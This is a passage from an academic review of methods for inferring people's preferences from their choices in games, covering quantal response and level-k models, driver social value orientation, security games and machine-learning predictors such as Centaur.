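The four behavioural methods' estimates were often very close to the true payoff but sometimes far off. For quantal response, one likely reason is that the formula divides by how often the opponent takes the relevant action. If the opponent takes it one time in ten, any error in the rest of the calculation grows tenfold. Quantal regret averages over many possible payoffs, which keeps its estimates away from the extremes.

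The quantal response method also had an advantage, because its sensitivity of 1.05 was the value that best fitted this same experiment with all the payoffs known. An observer who did not know the payoffs could not have calculated it. Quantal regret used a rule of thumb to set its parameter, and Noti got the same ranking after learning that parameter from the other eleven games.

Selten and Chmura had found that the four behavioural models predicted these players' choices about equally well. In the recovery test, both sampling methods recovered the payoffs significantly better than impulse balance did. Models that predict choices about equally well can therefore imply different payoffs.

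### Recovering the value of a good

Selten and Chmura's players had 200 rounds to adjust their play. Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, a thesis at the University of Alberta, tested recovery on people who were playing each game for the first time. Online workers played 24 games with three actions per player, and saw only the payoffs in points. Chui then rewrote each payoff as a number of units of a good plus a payment. For example, if a unit is worth 20 points, a payoff of 60 could become two units and a payment of 20, or four units and a payment of −20. Chui used the model to estimate what a unit was worth from the units, the payments and the choices.

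The payments solve the problem of scale because a point of payment has a known worth, so the model can estimate the sensitivity and the value of the good together. When Chui set all the payments to zero, the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

Some of the models include people who don't think about the other player at all, and a quantal cognitive hierarchy puts them at level 0. People at level 1 choose noisily in response to level 0, people at level 2 respond to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Researchers usually assume that level-0 players choose at random. Chui also tried having them follow a weighted mixture of rules of thumb. The rules favour the action with the highest possible payoff, the one with the best worst case, the one that could lead to the most equal outcome, and the one that could lead to the largest combined payoff.

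The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value of a unit, over 25 random ways of splitting the payoffs.

| Model | Value 5 | Value 10 | Value 20 | Value 40 | Value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 288% | 64% | 29% | 20% |
| Quantal response, plus random players | 827% | 204% | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| Quantal response | 14% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 32% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
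| Quantal response, plus rules of thumb | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, rules of thumb at level 0 | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Rules of thumb only | 13% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 12% |

Quantal response with added random players did no better than Nash equilibrium when a unit was worth 5, 10 or 20, as judged by their overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals. This is surprising because the model becomes plain quantal response when the share of random players is zero, so its best fit to the recorded choices must be at least as good as that of plain quantal response. Yet its estimates of the unit's value were up to about sixty times worse than those of plain quantal response. The random players probably act like the constant tremble described earlier, which hides how strong a preference is.

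Errors in the recovered value carry over into predictions about people's welfare. Chui estimated each model on half of the games and used it to predict people's average payoff in the other half. When a unit was worth 5, the prediction was off by 12 percent for the best cognitive hierarchy model, 24 percent for plain quantal response and 1,681 percent for Nash equilibrium.

In one of the additional versions of the experiment, which used a filtered set of games, no model was significantly better than any other.

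Both recovery tests use the experimenter's payoffs as the correct answer. If a player cares about her opponent's money, a method that inferred her utility perfectly would be marked wrong. Two of Chui's rules of thumb also depend on the other player's payoff, so some of their success may come from social preferences that the model treats as a lack of strategy. The comparison does not distinguish social preferences from a lack of strategy.

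### Predicting choices in new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models on 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies, in which people played 142 games without prior experience. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested its predictions on the rest.

Wright and Leyton-Brown could not compare Nash equilibrium with the other models unchanged. In 82 percent of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, so the likelihood of the data was zero. They therefore added a fixed chance of choosing at random. Even then, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the ten studies.

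The behavioural models rest on two ideas. One is that people make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more, as in quantal response equilibrium. The other is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In the hiding game, a seeker who reasons one step expects the hider to choose at random, so he searches the attic, where the prize is larger. A hider who reasons two steps foresees this and chooses the cellar.

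Models that assume only that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more predicted choices better in some studies. Models that assume only limited reasoning did better in others and in the pooled data. The most accurate of the five published models, quantal level-*k*, combines both assumptions. This suggests that noisy choice and mistaken beliefs are separate features of behaviour, and that leaving either out of a model will lead to misinterpreting its effects.

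A very large likelihood ratio can come from a small improvement in predicting each choice. Under one of the weaker models, the pooled data were about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as under random guessing. Over 13,863 choices, a model can reach this ratio by giving each observed choice only 1.5 percent more probability than guessing would, for instance 50.75 percent instead of 50.

The winning model's parameters also took values that did not fit their intended meaning. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore searched for simpler variants and found one with fewer parameters, more plausible values and better predictions. Their later paper, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), again made predictions much better by replacing random choice at level 0 with richer rules. Chui's rules of thumb come from these rules.

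### Predicting drivers

The games in that comparison have known payoffs and no explicit social preferences. On a motorway, a car has to work out both what another driver wants and how much he cares about others, within a few seconds. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, described each driver by an angle φ, called social value orientation:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

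At 0 degrees the driver is selfish, at 45 degrees he weighs both rewards equally, and at −45 degrees he wants to do better than the other. The reward covers things like delay, comfort and distance from other cars, and the researchers learned it from recorded traffic by inverse reinforcement learning. As two cars approach each other, the program repeats three steps:

1. For each of several angles, work out the path that a driver with that angle would take, assuming a Nash equilibrium between the drivers.
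2. Compare these paths with what the driver has actually done.
3. Use the angle that matches best to predict where he will go next.

The researchers tested this on 92 merges from a busy Los Angeles highway. In the baseline, each driver plans a path while treating the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Model | Squared error in position, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 |
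| Game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Game with an angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

The published 25 percent gain includes the effect of treating traffic as a game at all. Compared with the game between selfish drivers, the updated angle reduces the error by about 20 percent, and the fixed angle reduces it by 13 percent.

The fixed angle is better evidence than the updated angle that drivers have social preferences. In one merge, the estimate for the second driver went from selfish to cooperative as he dropped back, then returned to selfish once the first car had merged. A lasting attitude to other people does not change twice in a few seconds, so the updated angle may partly describe the manoeuvre itself. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others, but this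 may reflect the task of merging more than the drivers' character. The model assumes that drivers always maximise their utility, and it was not compared with a model of selfish drivers who make mistakes.

### Acting on the predictions

The 2004 negotiation program passed an action test by earning 37 percent more than the Nash equilibrium program. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger action test in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), with 547 people and 11,102 games. The game was inspired by the terminals of Los Angeles airport. A defender has three guards for eight targets and decides how likely each target is to be guarded. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target, getting a reward if it is unguarded and a penalty if it is guarded.

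At the time, the best program against human attackers was one called MATCH, which did not model them at all. It only limited how much the defender could lose if the attacker made a mistake. MATCH had beaten a program that assumed logit choice based on expected payoffs, even after researchers carefully re-estimated the sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues kept the logit rule but replaced the expected payoff with a learned function:

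utility of a target = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The three weights in the learned function come from the choices of 33 people in ten games. Suppose target A has a guard 30 percent of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −6, while target B has a guard half the time, a reward of 10 and a penalty of −1. B has the higher expected payoff, 4.5 against 3.8, so the old model, with its usual sensitivity of 0.76, predicts that 63 percent of attackers will pick B. The learned function predicts that 62 percent will pick A, because attackers give so much weight to the chance of a guard.

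In a statistical test on 100 other sets of payoffs, the learned function was compatible with people's choices in 51 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the old model. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the attacker's utility lowered the figure from 51 to 44 percent, so including the other player's payoffs did not improve predictions in this game.

The next table shows how often the new program earned the defender significantly more or less than a rival program across 22 sets of payoffs.

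| Rival program | Attackers | New program better | New program worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 1 |
| MATCH with the learned utility | Online workers | 8 | 2 |
| MATCH with the learned utility and a tuned limit on losses | Online workers | 5 | 3 |
| MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 3 |
| Program that expects perfect rationality | Intelligence experts | 19 | 0 |
| MATCH, 24 targets | Online workers | 8 | 3 |
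| MATCH, 24 targets, after re-estimating the weights | Online workers | 11 | 1 |

These comparisons nearly separate the effect of the utility function from that of the choice rule. The logit program lost to MATCH with expected payoffs as the utility, but won 8 to 2 when both programs used the learned utility. The learned utility also improved MATCH, which beat its original version 11 to 3. Modelling the noise in people's choices therefore helped only when the utility was roughly right.

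The researchers chose payoffs for which the programs recommended different strategies, so the differences are probably larger than in ordinary games. The learned function is also hard to interpret as a preference. The weight on the guard depends on both how much an attacker dislikes being caught and how he thinks about probabilities, and all three weights changed when the researchers estimated them for experts or for 24 targets. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found that models of this kind predict significantly better than the standard logit model, and that adding elements of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, improves them further.

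### Predicting without a utility function

If the goal is only to predict, an observer can train a neural network directly on people's choices. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Their network takes in the eight payoffs and returns the probability of each action, without assumptions about utility, noise or beliefs.

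On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the network scores 100, Nash equilibrium scored 24, and a model with one step of reasoning, logit noise and a dislike of risk scored 82. A few parameters therefore account for most of what the network learned, but people also behave in regular ways that the standard model doesn't capture.

The network predicts how likely someone is to take an action, but it doesn't show what she wants or whether the action would make her better off. Nothing in its design ensures accurate predictions when incentives fall outside the range it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues tested it on new games, but these came from the same family as the training games. Fehr and colleagues found that a machine-learning method without a utility function can fail badly when people face a new kind of decision.

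In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues took the same approach much further with Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments so that it can predict choices in any experiment a researcher can describe in words. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) confirms that Centaur predicts well but finds it unreliable as a simulated participant. In a task where the better option changes partway through, people adapt, but Centaur tends to repeat the same choice indefinitely when it makes its own series of choices.

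The way researchers score predictions may explain the difference. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, it is given her real earlier choices. People often repeat themselves, so copying the last choice will be right much of the time. When Centaur has only its own earlier choices to go on, copying keeps it repeating the same choice.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a two-step task, in which a person's first choice affects which options she gets next. Some people plan ahead, and others repeat what last brought a reward. When Centaur made its own choices, it produced a similar mixture of planners and repeaters. When it predicted real people's choices in this task, it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 60 percent. The paper also points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning, so its similar behaviour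 need not come from similar thinking.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) takes this objection further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from humans. If so, a good fit is weak evidence about what goes on in people's minds, including what they value.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using recent versions of Centaur to simulate data for planned experiments, such as the choices of a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. It says researchers must keep checking any such simulator against data from real people. That check is easiest for experiments that resemble past ones and hardest for a new tax or market, where nobody has made any choices yet.

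### Keeping the utility and learning the noise

Zhu and colleagues also built hybrids, which keep a utility function and use neural networks only for noise and reasoning. Their standard model applies one sensitivity to every game, whereas the hybrid uses a network to set the sensitivity for each game from its payoffs. A second network sets how noisy the player expects her opponent to be. With two steps of reasoning for everyone, this hybrid scored 96, and letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised the score only to 97. Allowing people to be noisier in some games than in others therefore closes most of the gap between the standard model and the pure network. Variation in the player's own noise mattered more than variation in the noise she expected from her opponent.

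Zhu and colleagues interpret this noise as difficulty. They built an index of how complex a game is from features such as the number of reasoning steps it requires. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their answers in games with a higher index, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

A hybrid should predict better than a pure network when payoffs change, because its utility function still applies, but its learned sensitivity may not. Similarly, in the 24-target security game, the weights estimated with eight targets worked less well until the researchers estimated them again. Training a hybrid on games with small payoffs and using it to predict choices in games with large ones would test this directly.

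The hybrid's utility function also counts only the player's own money, although its network takes both players' payoffs as input and the index of complexity includes inequality between the players. Suppose someone hesitates to take 50 points because it would leave the other player with 5. The hybrid can represent her hesitation only as lower sensitivity in that game, so her concern for the other player would be mistaken for difficulty. Adding envy and guilt parameters to the utility function would help to show whether this happens. If people then appeared less noisy in unequal games, some of what the network had learned as noise was a social preference.
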